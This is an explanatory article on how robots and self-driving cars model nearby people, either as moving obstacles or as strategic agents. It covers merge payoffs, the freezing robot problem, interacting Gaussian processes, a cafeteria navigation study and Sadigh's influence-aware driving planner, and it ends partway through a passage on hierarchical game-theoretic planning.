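# Modelling people as noise or as strategic agents in AI systems that act around them

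## What it means to predict a person as noise or as an agent

When an AI system acts near people, the results depend partly on what those people choose to do. A self-driving car looks for a gap in traffic as other drivers speed up or slow down, and a chatbot gives advice that its user may follow or ignore. Engineers therefore give such systems a *human model*, the part of the system's planning that predicts what a person will do. The *planner* is the algorithm that uses these predictions to choose the system's actions. It picks the option with the highest expected *reward*, a number that scores outcomes. Researchers also use rewards to describe what people want. For example, a driver's reward might rise a little with speed and fall steeply with a crash.

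Engineers still disagree about what a model of a person should contain. Sadigh, a roboticist at Stanford, says in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that the self-driving industry commonly assumes people act as outside disturbances, much like moving obstacles. Sadigh prefers to model them as approximately rational agents whom a car can influence. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, illustrate the disagreement with a car that joins a highway among four vehicles whose intentions it does not know. They criticise predicting first and planning afterwards because it neglects how the vehicles affect one another. They also criticise most of the alternatives for assuming fully rational drivers with known objectives.

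The distinction between noise and agents comes from game theory. A *game* consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player that depends on what all of them do. *Operational Research* (2023), a reference work, distinguishes players from "nature", a dummy player whose moves follow a fixed and known probability distribution. An engineer who models a person as noise treats that person as nature.

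### A car merging in front of a driver

Suppose a self-driving car needs to move into a lane where a human driver is approaching from behind. The car can merge or wait, and the driver can yield or maintain speed. The payoffs below are invented, but their ranking is realistic.

| | Driver yields | Driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Car merges** | car +10, driver −1 | car −100, driver −50 |
| **Car waits** | car 0, driver 0 | car 0, driver +2 |

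Suppose that 10% of the drivers in the car's recordings slowed down at this spot. A *moving-obstacle model* is a human model whose predictions do not depend on what the machine does, so it predicts a 10% chance of yielding whether the car merges or waits. Merging is then worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89, against 0 for waiting, so the car waits. It also waits for every later driver, because the prediction stays at 10% and merging is better than waiting only if the chance of yielding is above 10/11, or about 91%. Roboticists call the general form of this standstill the freezing robot problem.

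A *best-response model* assumes instead that the person takes the machine's plan as given and does what is best for themselves. If the car merges, the driver compares −1 for yielding with −50 for keeping speed, and yields. If the car waits, the driver compares 0 with +2, and keeps speed. The planner then chooses between +10 for merging and 0 for waiting, so the car merges. With the same payoffs and road as before, changing the human model has moved the value of merging by 99 points.

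Both predictions can fit the same recordings. Suppose every driver yields to a merging car, no driver yields otherwise, and someone merged in 10% of the recorded cases. Drivers then yield in 10% of cases overall (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0). The moving-obstacle model matches this average, but it also puts the chance of a driver yielding to a merging car at 10%, when it is actually 100%.

### Three questions inside "strategic or stochastic"

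Models of people can differ in whether the person's behaviour depends on the machine's action, whether it is aimed at a goal, and whether the person reasons or learns about the machine. The usual distinction between strategic and stochastic people treats these three questions as one. But a model can include one of these features without another, and any of these models can include randomness.

A planner's prediction of a person depends on the machine's action only if the planner uses a conditional probability. P(human action) is the chance that a driver yields, averaged over everything the car might do, while P(human action | machine action) is the chance that the driver yields given that the car merges. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, measured the difference using data from the self-driving company Waymo.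 They trained one neural network on 19 million traffic scenes to make both kinds of prediction. For the conditional predictions, they gave the network the path one vehicle went on to take and had it predict what the other vehicles would do. Including that path reduced the average error by about 10% across more than eight million pairs of vehicles.

That average probably understates how much conditioning helps in a merge. Tolstaya and colleagues also scored how strongly each pair of vehicles interacted, using the mutual information between their futures (how much knowing one future reduces uncertainty about the other). Strong interactions were rare, so most of the pairs in the average had little effect on each other. In scenes with high scores, conditioning often reduced the error by much more. In one of them, a vehicle yielded to a turning car at an intersection. This matched the conditional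 prediction, whereas the unconditional prediction was that the vehicle would cross.

Conditioning on recorded behaviour, however, can confuse correlation with causation. Two cars in parallel lanes may slow down together because a traffic light has changed, and Tolstaya and colleagues' network cannot distinguish this from one car slowing because of the other. The same confusion could be dangerous in the merge example. If human drivers mostly merge once the car behind has already begun to slow, merging and yielding will go together in the recordings even if nobody ever braked for a merge. A planner must predict what the driver behind would do if its own car merged, and a correlation in old data may not be enough for that.

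Using a machine's plan to predict how a person will respond also raises practical difficulties. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) points out that a predictor that takes the car's plan as an input needs that plan to stay fixed during the prediction, so it cannot account for a car that adjusts as the other driver responds. The paper instead simulates the scene step by step, so that each vehicle can react to the others' last moves. *CARE* (2026), a paper on transport robots that a person guides, adds that a safety check may alter a planned action before the robot carries it out. The prediction is then based on a movement that the robot never makes.

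Some people do not respond to a robot because they are unaware of it or unwilling to react. In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025), the planner starts from a mixture of possible kinds of behaviour and revises the weights as the person moves. Even a small share of such people can change which decision is right. In the merge example, if more than one driver in eleven never brakes for a merging car, merging does more harm than good on average, even if all the others yield.

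Whether behaviour is aimed at a goal is separate from whether it is random. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) distinguishes agents from devices by the kind of description an observer uses. A device description lists what the system does in response to each input, while an agent description names what the system is trying to achieve. An agent in the paper takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, so an agent with a large ε looks erratic even though it has a goal.

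Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. They computed the probability of its path if it was heading for one of the balloons, and the probability if it was following a fixed rule based on the square in front of it and its own last move. With equal prior odds, the probability that the triangle is an agent is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. The method classified the triangle as an agent on some paths and as a rule-following device on others. A thermostat is near the boundary, because "start heating if it is cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle, since the same system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

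For a planner, the more useful description of a person is the one that predicts better, and goals have a clear advantage here. A list of past responses covers only situations like those in the data, while a goal also yields predictions for new ones. For example, a driver who has never met a self-driving car presumably still prefers braking to crashing. These predictions depend on getting the goal right. Sadigh represents a driver's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as distances to other cars and to the edge of the road, and learns the weights from people in a driving simulator. If the sum leaves out something that drivers care about, the model will make wrong predictions in new situations too, and may assign them high confidence.

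Having a goal and responding to the robot are separate properties. A pedestrian who hurries to a bus stop without noticing a robot has a goal but does not respond to the robot. *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) models a person who does respond, without needing any assumption about what the person wants. It draws the person's next action at random from a distribution that depends on the history of the encounter and on the robot's next action.

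A person may also think about the machine itself, but the driver in the best-response model reacts to the merge without wondering why the car is merging or whether it would back off if the gap closed. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017), a survey of work at Berkeley, reports that people who watch a robot arm judge its confidence from the timing of its movements and identify its target sooner when it exaggerates its reach. If people learn from what a machine does, each action also affects how they will treat it next time, and a model of a single encounter leaves that out.

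### The general game and its three difficulties

Dragan's survey puts all of this into one formulation, a game between a human H and a robot R that unfolds over time. The state x describes the world, the robot and the person. At each step the robot takes an action u_R and the person takes an action u_H, and the two actions together change the state. Each side adds up its own reward over the T steps of the encounter:

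$$R_R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t; \theta_R), \qquad R_H = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_H(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t; \theta_H)$$

This is a game because each player's reward depends on both players' actions. The parameters θ represent what each side wants. In the merge example, θ_H might include how much the driver minds losing a car's length. Neither side necessarily knows the other's θ, so each can treat the other's behaviour as evidence about it.

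In game theory, playing rationally usually means playing an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Dragan gives three reasons against the natural prediction that the person plays this game rationally: the game is computationally intractable, it has many equilibria when the two rewards differ, and people do not make everyday decisions this way.

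Computation has become less of an obstacle since 2017. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) finds equilibria for intersections, lane merges and overtaking in seconds on ordinary hardware. The method searches joint paths for all the vehicles and discards any in which one vehicle could do better by changing only its own path. This is still too slow for a car that has to keep revising its plan in traffic, so the method computes one solution for the whole manoeuvre and then carries it out.

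The same work illustrates the problem of many equilibria. In one scenario, a vehicle crosses a second vehicle's lane to reach a third's. Engle and colleagues found equilibria ranging from an aggressive merge to an over-cautious one, with more ordinary merges in between. Even the simple merge example has two equilibria. Their algorithm chooses among equilibria using an overall objective that the user supplies, which is reasonable when one designer controls every vehicle. But a human driver has not agreed to that objective and may be playing a different equilibrium from the one the car has computed.

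The best evidence on how people decide comes from outside robotics. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices from 4,900 people in 2,416 two-player games. They scored each theory on a scale from 0%, no better than random guessing, to 100%, as good as a neural network trained on the same choices. Equilibrium play scored 24%. A model of people who think one step ahead, dislike risk and make errors scored 82%. Letting the depth of reasoning and the amount of error vary with the game raised that score to 97%.

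These were single games against changing opponents, with no feedback, so they are better evidence about first encounters than about habits. Experience does not make people play the equilibrium either. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) cites studies of repeated rock-paper-scissors, where equilibrium play would be unpredictable but people tend to repeat a winning move and drop a losing one. People's failure to play the equilibrium is the most lasting of Dragan's three reasons, because faster computers would not correct a prediction that assumes they do. The results of Zhu and colleagues do not support modelling people as noise, however, because a fairly simple account of people who pursue their own payoffs and make mistakes captured most of what was predictable.

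### The main positions

Researchers have mostly replaced the full game with simpler human models, which answer the three questions differently.

| Human model | Depends on the machine's action? | Aimed at a goal? | Reasons or learns about the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle | No | Sometimes | No |
| Best response | Yes | Yes, the person's own | No, takes its plan as given |
| Noisy-rational: better actions are likelier, but mistakes happen | Can do | Yes, imperfectly | Usually not |
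| Strategic or adapting person | Yes | Yes, the person's own | Yes |
| Partner in an assistance game: both sides share a reward that only the person knows | Yes | Yes, a shared one | Yes |

The same choice arises for language assistants, where the human model often has to explain a person's feedback. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) described the human model as whatever relates the feedback a system receives to the reward in the person's head. Developers typically use the noisy-rational model, which Dragan said can be useful but is "completely wrong".

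## People as uncertain moving obstacles

The moving-obstacle model did badly in the merge example, where it left the car waiting for a gap that any driver would have opened. Yet according to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study of robots moving among people before 2010 predicted the people first and chose the robot's path afterwards. This approach makes sense because the model needs no theory of what people want. Its inputs are positions and speeds, which sensors measure, and engineers can check its predictions against recordings. A driver's reward is much harder to check, because different rewards can produce the same driving.

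The model also gives a machine no reason to pressure people, because edging forward never raises the predicted chance that a driver will yield. When the model underestimates people's willingness to make room, the usual result is a needless stop rather than a crash, although pedestrians may learn that such a vehicle always yields.

### Simple and learned predictors

The simplest moving-obstacle model assumes constant velocity, meaning that a person keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction. If p_t is the person's position now, the predicted position k steps later is

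$$\hat{p}_{t+k} = p_t + k\,(p_t - p_{t-1})$$

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared this rule with neural networks on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places. Each method used 3.2 seconds of a walk to predict the next 4.8. The constant-velocity predictions were off by 0.39 metres on average, against 0.44 and 0.45 metres for two leading networks. To compare the rule with networks that generate many possible paths, Schöller and colleagues also added random variation to its direction and scored each method on its best of 20 predictions. The rule again had the lowest average error, 0.28 metres against 0.32 for a network called Social GAN, though Social GAN did better in three of the five places.

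This is partly because the networks had learned the layout of their training scenes. In four of the five scenes most people walked across the image, and in the fifth most walked up or down it. One basic network, trained on the first four, was off by 2.91 metres in the fifth, while the constant-velocity rule was off by 0.27 metres. Information about neighbouring pedestrians did not help the networks. But most of the recorded people walked in nearly straight lines, which suits a rule that can only predict straight lines.

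More accurate predictions do not always make a robot navigate better. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, tested both predictors on a real robot in a small lab space with people who walked normally, ignored the robot or suddenly turned back. Social GAN was more accurate in all three conditions (an error of 0.26 metres against 0.39 when people walked normally), but the two predictors showed no statistically significant difference in how close the robot came to people or how quickly it reached its goal. With 10 or 20 trials per condition for each predictor, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

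*Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Aslam, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) did find a benefit from learned prediction. With one pedestrian nearby, a delivery robot kept at least 0.50 metres away using a learned predictor and 0.31 metres using constant velocity. With two or three pedestrians, the learned predictor still kept the robot further away, but the robot took longer to arrive. This evidence is thin, since each predictor had only ten runs and the pedestrians followed set routes. The learned predictor still modelled pedestrians as moving obstacles, because it used their past positions and not the robot's plan.

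Assuming constant velocity has also worked surprisingly well in simulated driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced PDM-Closed, a planner that assumes every other road user keeps its current velocity. It simulates 15 candidate paths for its own car, scores them for progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, and picks the best. If even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 in traffic that reacts to the car and 93 in traffic that does not. Three learned planners scored between 50 and 73. An extended version of PDM-Closed won the benchmark's 2023 competition.

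These scores compare whole planners, so they do not isolate the predictor's effect, and the benchmark's traffic is unusually easy to predict. In the non-reactive mode, other vehicles replay their recorded paths, so they are moving obstacles. In the reactive mode, they follow a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. PDM-Closed uses the same rule to generate its candidate paths, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, warns that this overlap may give rule-based planners an unfair advantage. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule-following traffic with simulated drivers learned from recordings, and the strengths of learned planners became clearer. On the original benchmark, *CaRL* (2025) was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both modes, by about one point.

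### Chance constraints and worst-case sets

A planner also needs a rule for how much risk to accept. A *chance constraint* is an upper limit on the probability of a collision, and the planner picks the best path that stays within it. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), gives a simple approximation. Suppose the predictions for the robot and the person are bell-shaped distributions with means μ_R and μ_H and covariances Σ_R and Σ_H, which describe their spread. Then

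$$P(\text{collision}) \approx A \cdot \mathcal{N}(\mu_R - \mu_H;\ 0,\ \Sigma_R + \Sigma_H)$$

where A is the small area that the robot occupies and 𝒩 is the normal density. Other planners, as *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) describes, keep a larger distance from a person when the prediction is less certain.

A *worst-case reachable set* does without probabilities. It contains every position that the person could reach by a given time, however unlikely. For someone at p₀ who can move at up to v metres per second in any direction, the set after t seconds is a disc:

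$$\mathcal{S}(t) = \{\,p : \lVert p - p_0 \rVert \le v\,t\,\}$$

If the robot's path avoids these sets, with a margin for the size of both bodies, the person cannot cause a collision without exceeding the speed limit. This is the strongest guarantee a moving-obstacle model can offer, because it holds whatever the person wants or believes.

These sets leave the robot less room to move. For a person who can move at 2 metres per second, the disc has a radius of 4 metres after two seconds and covers about 50 square metres. A robot can keep the sets small by predicting only as far ahead as the time it needs to stop. It can also widen its predictions only when the model starts to fail, a compromise discussed later.

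### The freezing robot problem

Probabilistic predictions also spread out over time. In a standard tracking method called the Kalman filter, the covariance Σ of a person's predicted state (position and velocity) grows at each step according to

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = F\,\Sigma_t F^{\top} + W$$

where F describes how the person moves from one step to the next and W is the uncertainty that each step adds. New observations would shrink Σ, but a planner that looks into the future has none yet.

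Suppose a person is walking towards a robot down the middle of a corridor 6 metres wide. The planner's estimate of the person's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second, and the planner keeps two standard deviations clear on each side of the person's predicted position. One second ahead, this blocks a strip 1.2 metres wide. Five seconds ahead, the strip is 6 metres wide and fills the corridor. The person will take up only about half a metre of it, but the planner rates every path past them as unsafe. The robot then stops or turns away, a failure known as the freezing robot problem.

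Some researchers tried to reduce the uncertainty by building more accurate models of individual walkers. Others kept the predicted uncertainty artificially small, reasoning that the robot would soon see more and could plan again. Both approaches help when people are far apart.

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, argued that the uncertainty is not the real cause. Trautman's thesis sets out the argument by supposing that the planner knows the exact future path z̄ of each of n people. The cost of a robot path f_R is then

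$$J(f_R) = c(f_R,\ \bar{z}_1, \ldots, \bar{z}_n)$$

Each extra person takes up some of the free space, so the best remaining path can only get worse as the crowd grows. Adding uncertainty back shrinks the free space further, because each person might then be in more places. A group walking shoulder to shoulder would part for someone coming the other way, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed finds no gap and sends the robot around them.

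In this argument, "perfect prediction" means only that the planner knows paths that will not change in response to the robot. A perfect prediction of what the group would do if the robot kept going would include the gap. The argument is therefore a case against independent predictions, not accurate ones. It also doesn't show how dense a crowd must be before assuming independence causes serious trouble, which only an experiment can settle.

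### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the robot and the people together. They started with a separate prediction for each, using a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole smooth paths. They then multiplied these predictions by an interaction term ψ that makes near-collisions unlikely:

$$p(f_R, f_1, \ldots, f_n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\ \psi(f_R, f_1, \ldots, f_n) \prod_{i \in \{R,1,\ldots,n\}} p(f_i \mid z_i)$$

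Here f_i is the path of person i, z stands for the observations so far, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The term ψ contains one factor for each pair of walkers, robot included, at each time step. If two walkers are a distance d apart, their factor is

$$1 - \alpha \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The parameter h is roughly the closest that pedestrians come to each other, and α sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths touch, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at distance 3h. Combinations of paths that collide therefore become very unlikely, while those in which everyone moves aside a little stay likely.

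The planner finds the most likely combination, and the robot takes the first step of its path in that combination. The planner then observes the crowd again and repeats this. If a person doesn't make room, the new observations gradually outweigh the assumption that they will, and the robot goes around them.

Trautman also considered predicting people's paths conditional on the robot's path, but rejected this, arguing that it would assume everyone gives way and make the robot aggressive. The joint distribution gives priority to neither the robot nor the people. But it does not treat people as strategic. In the model they have no rewards and make no choices, and the interaction term makes some combinations of paths more likely than others. A later version adds likely destinations, such as the food counters in a cafeteria, but these only shape the predicted paths.

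An early test used ten recorded scenes in which a pedestrian walked through a crowd. Given the same start and finish, the new method took paths about as long as the pedestrian's, while a planner with independent predictions took paths about 9% longer than the new method's. But the recorded crowd had made room for a person, so the test could not show that people would make room for a robot.

### The cafeteria study

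For *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues therefore tested a robot in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. It had to travel 6 metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, moving at up to 0.3 metres per second. Signs warned customers about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, and the planners accounted for the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Over about three months, the team collected 488 runs from around 800 attempts.

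| Control method | Expects people to make room? | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative planner | No | 126 | 63% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes | Yes | 89 | 28% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes with several possible destinations | Yes | 108 | 19% |
| Reactive planner | No | 80 | None, by design |
| Human with a remote control | Left to the human | 85 | None, by design |

A run was unsafe if the operator had to stop the robot because it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision. The non-cooperative planner used the more detailed individual predictions, which included several destinations, but it had no interaction term. Its runs were still unsafe more than twice as often as those of the basic interacting version, which suggests that the interaction term mattered more than detailed predictions of each person.

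The two planners that did not expect people to make room failed in different ways. The non-cooperative planner searched for free space along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid a collision. Independent predictions do not ensure that a planner errs on the side of caution if it can choose a risky detour. The reactive planner could only drive straight ahead or stop. It predicted people's movements half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop, and chose the fastest speed with a collision probability below 0.3. It was always safe, but at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre it made no progress until the crowd thinned.

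The main result is that the non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the best interacting planner (63% against 19%). This probably overstates the difference, because the non-cooperative planner faced denser crowds. About 46% of its runs were in the four densest bands, against 19% for the best interacting planner. If the interacting planner had faced the same mix of crowds, with its unsafe rate in each band unchanged, it would have been unsafe about 32% of the time. The non-cooperative planner's rate is still about twice that.

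Trautman and colleagues also report that their best planner performed comparably to human operators at densities near 1 person per square metre. This comparison can only refer to travel time in completed runs, because all the planners that attempted crowds above 0.8 people per square metre, where customers stood almost shoulder to shoulder, consistently failed. All five of the best planner's runs in the two densest bands were unsafe.

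Another limit is that the operator, Trautman, followed within a few metres of the robot on every run, so customers may have made room for Trautman as well as for the robot. This affects the absolute rates more than the comparison between planners, since Trautman tried to behave the same way for each one. But Trautman also designed the method and decided when a run was unsafe, so Trautman's expectations could have influenced the comparison too. The results also come from a single cafeteria and a very slow robot.

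### Separate and joint prediction in driving

Driving researchers face a similar choice. *Marginal* prediction forecasts each road user separately, and *joint* prediction forecasts them together. If s_i is the future path of road user i, *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes the two as

$$p(s_1)\,p(s_2)\cdots p(s_n) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n)$$

A joint forecast of only the other vehicles still treats them as moving obstacles. A joint forecast can link their motion to the self-driving car's only if the car's own path is one of the paths s_i.

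Separate forecasts can contradict one another, for instance by predicting that two vehicles will drive through the same gap. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, warns that this can make a car brake needlessly hard or follow an unsafe plan. But separate prediction is easier to scale to many people, as *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) notes. Many benchmarks also still score each road user's forecast separately, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025). *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) points out that the benefit of joint prediction is hard to measure, because switching to a different kind of network changes the individual forecasts as well as the links between them.

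Forecasting the machine's path jointly with people's can also cause errors. In Poddar and colleagues' experiment, Social GAN predicted the robot's path along with the people's, so its predictions about the people could be wrong whenever the robot took a different path. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) argues that joint models assume idealised cooperation, which makes a car's plan unreliable when another driver does something unexpected. It therefore predicts the surrounding vehicles jointly and the car separately. *HYPE* (2025) still links its forecasts to the car, but makes a separate one for each plan the car is considering.

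## People who respond to the machine's plan

A planner that forecasts separately for each candidate plan has to predict how a driver would react to each one. The best-response model derives the reaction from the driver's own reward, so it can predict the reaction even to a merge that nobody has recorded.

The case for this model starts with the fact that a car changes what other drivers do, whether or not its planner allows for it. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) argues that cars which only try to stay out of people's way drive defensively and are hard for other people to read. Drivers ordinarily rely on influencing each other. For example, Sadigh points out that when a car needs to change lanes, it starts nudging into the new lane and the cars there slow down.

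### Planning around a predicted reply

Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis at Berkeley, sets out the method in detail. It begins with recorded driving, from which an algorithm learns the weights in the driver's reward R_H. The weighted features are distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed, heading, and distance from other cars. The algorithm assumes that a sequence of actions u_H becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises,

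$$P(u_H \mid x, u_R) \propto \exp\big(R_H(x, u_R, u_H)\big)$$

and it picks the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. Roboticists call this inverse reinforcement learning. Sadigh's recordings came from a single person, who drove in a simulator among autonomous cars on fixed routes.

On the road, the planner considers possible sequences of its own actions, u_R, over a short horizon. For each one it computes the driver's best response, and it then picks the sequence that leads to the best combined outcome for the car:

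$$u_H^*(x, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x,\ u_R,\ u_H^*(x, u_R)\big)$$

The second optimisation contains the first, so roboticists call the problem nested. The car carries out only the first step of the chosen sequence, observes what the driver did, and plans again.

In game theory this is a *leader-follower game*, in which one side commits first and the other responds. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) explains that the fixed order avoids an infinite regress, in which the car predicts the driver's prediction of the car's prediction, and so on. The fixed order also removes the need to find an equilibrium.

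Sadigh describes the planner's car and the other driver together as an *underactuated system*, the engineering term for a system with fewer controls than moving parts. A crane operator, for instance, drives the trolley directly but moves the hanging load only by moving the trolley. The planner likewise controls its own car directly and the other car only through its driver's response.

To improve a candidate plan, the planner needs to know how a small change to it would affect the car's reward:

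$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

The first term is the direct effect. The second is the effect through the driver, and with a moving-obstacle model it is zero. Its last factor, the driver's sensitivity to the car's plan, follows from the fact that a small change in u_H cannot improve R_H at the driver's best response:

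$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

In an invented example, let u_R be how far the car pushes into the lane and u_H how hard the driver brakes. Suppose the driver's reward is −a·u_H² − b·(u_R − u_H)², where a measures the driver's dislike of braking and b measures the dislike of braking too little or too much for the intrusion. The formula gives a sensitivity of b/(a + b). With a = 1 and b = 3, each extra unit of intrusion produces 0.75 units of braking. A driver who pays less attention to nearby cars has a smaller b. If b = 1/3, each extra unit of intrusion produces only 0.25 units of braking.

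### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh tested the planner in three situations. In each, a control car was rewarded for keeping up its speed and avoiding collisions, and an experimental car's reward had an extra term for an effect on the human driver. When the extra term penalised the driver's speed, the car merged in front of the driver. When it rewarded the car for getting the driver to move to one side, the car blocked two lanes so that the driver would take the third. At an intersection, the car was rewarded for letting the driver cross first, and it backed up slightly.

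Sadigh programmed the car to affect the driver, but nobody programmed these manoeuvres. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) notes that the method works well when the car's reward specifies the desired human behaviour, as it did here. But influence can also emerge from ordinary goals. Sadigh and colleagues report that the car merged in front of people simply to reach its own goal faster.

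Ten licensed drivers then met these cars in a simple simulator with a top-down view, a steering wheel and pedals. They drove more slowly when the car planned to slow them down, moved left or right as the car had planned, and crossed the intersection first more often when the car backed up. All these differences were statistically significant. The drivers' paths did not match the predictions exactly, which is unsurprising since the reward behind the predictions came from one other person.

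The planner can therefore find manoeuvres that work on real people, at least in a simulator. The study is weaker evidence for the best-response model, because almost any model in which drivers avoid crashes would predict that they brake when a car cuts in. A harder test would compare the best-response model's predictions with those of a network trained on how drivers react. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) do report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that the planner was more efficient than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle.

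### Probing an unfamiliar driver

One obvious weakness is that the planner treats the driver's reward as known and uses the same one for everybody. Some drivers never brake for a merging car, and even a considerate driver may be looking at a phone. The planner can instead keep several candidate rewards, indexed by θ, and give each a probability b(θ). After each action by the driver, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

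$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\,P(u_H \mid x, u_R, \theta)$$

A car that merely watches may learn very little this way. In the invented braking example, the attentive driver brakes by 0.75 times the intrusion and the distracted driver by 0.25 times. If the car stays in its lane, the intrusion is zero and both drivers do the same thing, but the further the car pushes in, the more their reactions differ. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, therefore gave the planner a reason to create such differences. In the thesis version, the car's reward becomes

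$$r_R + \lambda\,\big[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\big]$$

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the planner is about the driver. The term in brackets is the amount of uncertainty that an action removes, and λ sets how much the planner values removing it.

With this reward, the car nudged towards the driver's lane, braked in front of the driver, or inched into an intersection. Eight people aged 21 to 26 encountered the car in the same kind of simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Probing gave more accurate estimates than passive observation for both attentive and distracted drivers. The car then used these estimates to adjust its path, returning to its lane when the driver seemed distracted and, at the intersection, backing up to make room.

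The same method can estimate what a driver intends to do. In one of Sadigh's simulations, it was uncertain whether the driver beside the car wanted to move into its lane, so the car slowed down and shifted away to test whether the driver would take the space. The driver completed the merge sooner, although the car's reward did not include helping the driver.

Probing only partly answers the objection about unknown rewards. The planner chose between two candidate rewards, and the researchers made the distracted driver's by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions. The planner would still mispredict a driver who fits neither. Sadigh and colleagues also assumed that a driver's style stays fixed, though they acknowledged that a defensive driver might become aggressive when a car probes them. They did not test whether people would accept being probed. Probing can also be dangerous, because it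 is most informative when drivers react differently, and here the difference is that some fail to brake. Sadigh reports in the thesis that the car's reward was not good enough to prevent some dangerously close approaches and even collisions during the experiments.

### Drivers who try to influence the car

The merge example also shows how a planner can go wrong by assuming that its own car moves first. The merge has two equilibria. In one, the driver yields to the merging car, and in the other, the car waits while the driver keeps speed. Whichever side commits first gets the equilibrium it prefers. A driver who accelerates to close the gap is trying to commit first, and if the planner still predicts that this driver will yield, the two cars may crash.

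Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) argue in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* that the best-response model simply reverses the roles in older planners, which had the car adapt to a fixed human path. They also object that the model requires the driver to know the car's future path, which is realistic only for a very short time ahead. Sadigh defends it on the grounds that the planning horizon is short enough for people to extrapolate what the car is doing, but accepts that the model would fail against an adversary. A short horizon has a drawback, however, because the benefit of an overtaking manoeuvre may take several seconds to appear.

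Fisac and colleagues' solution was to plan at two levels. The upper level solves a game that lasts five seconds, in steps of half a second, using a simplified description of the road: the distance between the cars, their relative speed and their positions across the lanes. At each step the driver sees the car's current action but not its whole plan. The driver then chooses an action a_H with probability

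$$P(a_H \mid s, a_R) \propto \exp\big(Q_H(s, a_R, a_H)\big)$$

where s is the simplified situation, a_R is the car's current action, and Q_H is the driver's immediate reward plus the reward the driver can expect afterwards. Because Q_H looks ahead, the modelled driver can speed up now in order to make the car back off later. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the five seconds and stores the value of every situation to the car, V_R, in a table.

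The lower level plans the next half second with realistic vehicle motion, and adds the stored value of the situation in which that half second would end:

$$R_R = \sum_{t=0}^{M} r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t) + V_R(x^M)$$

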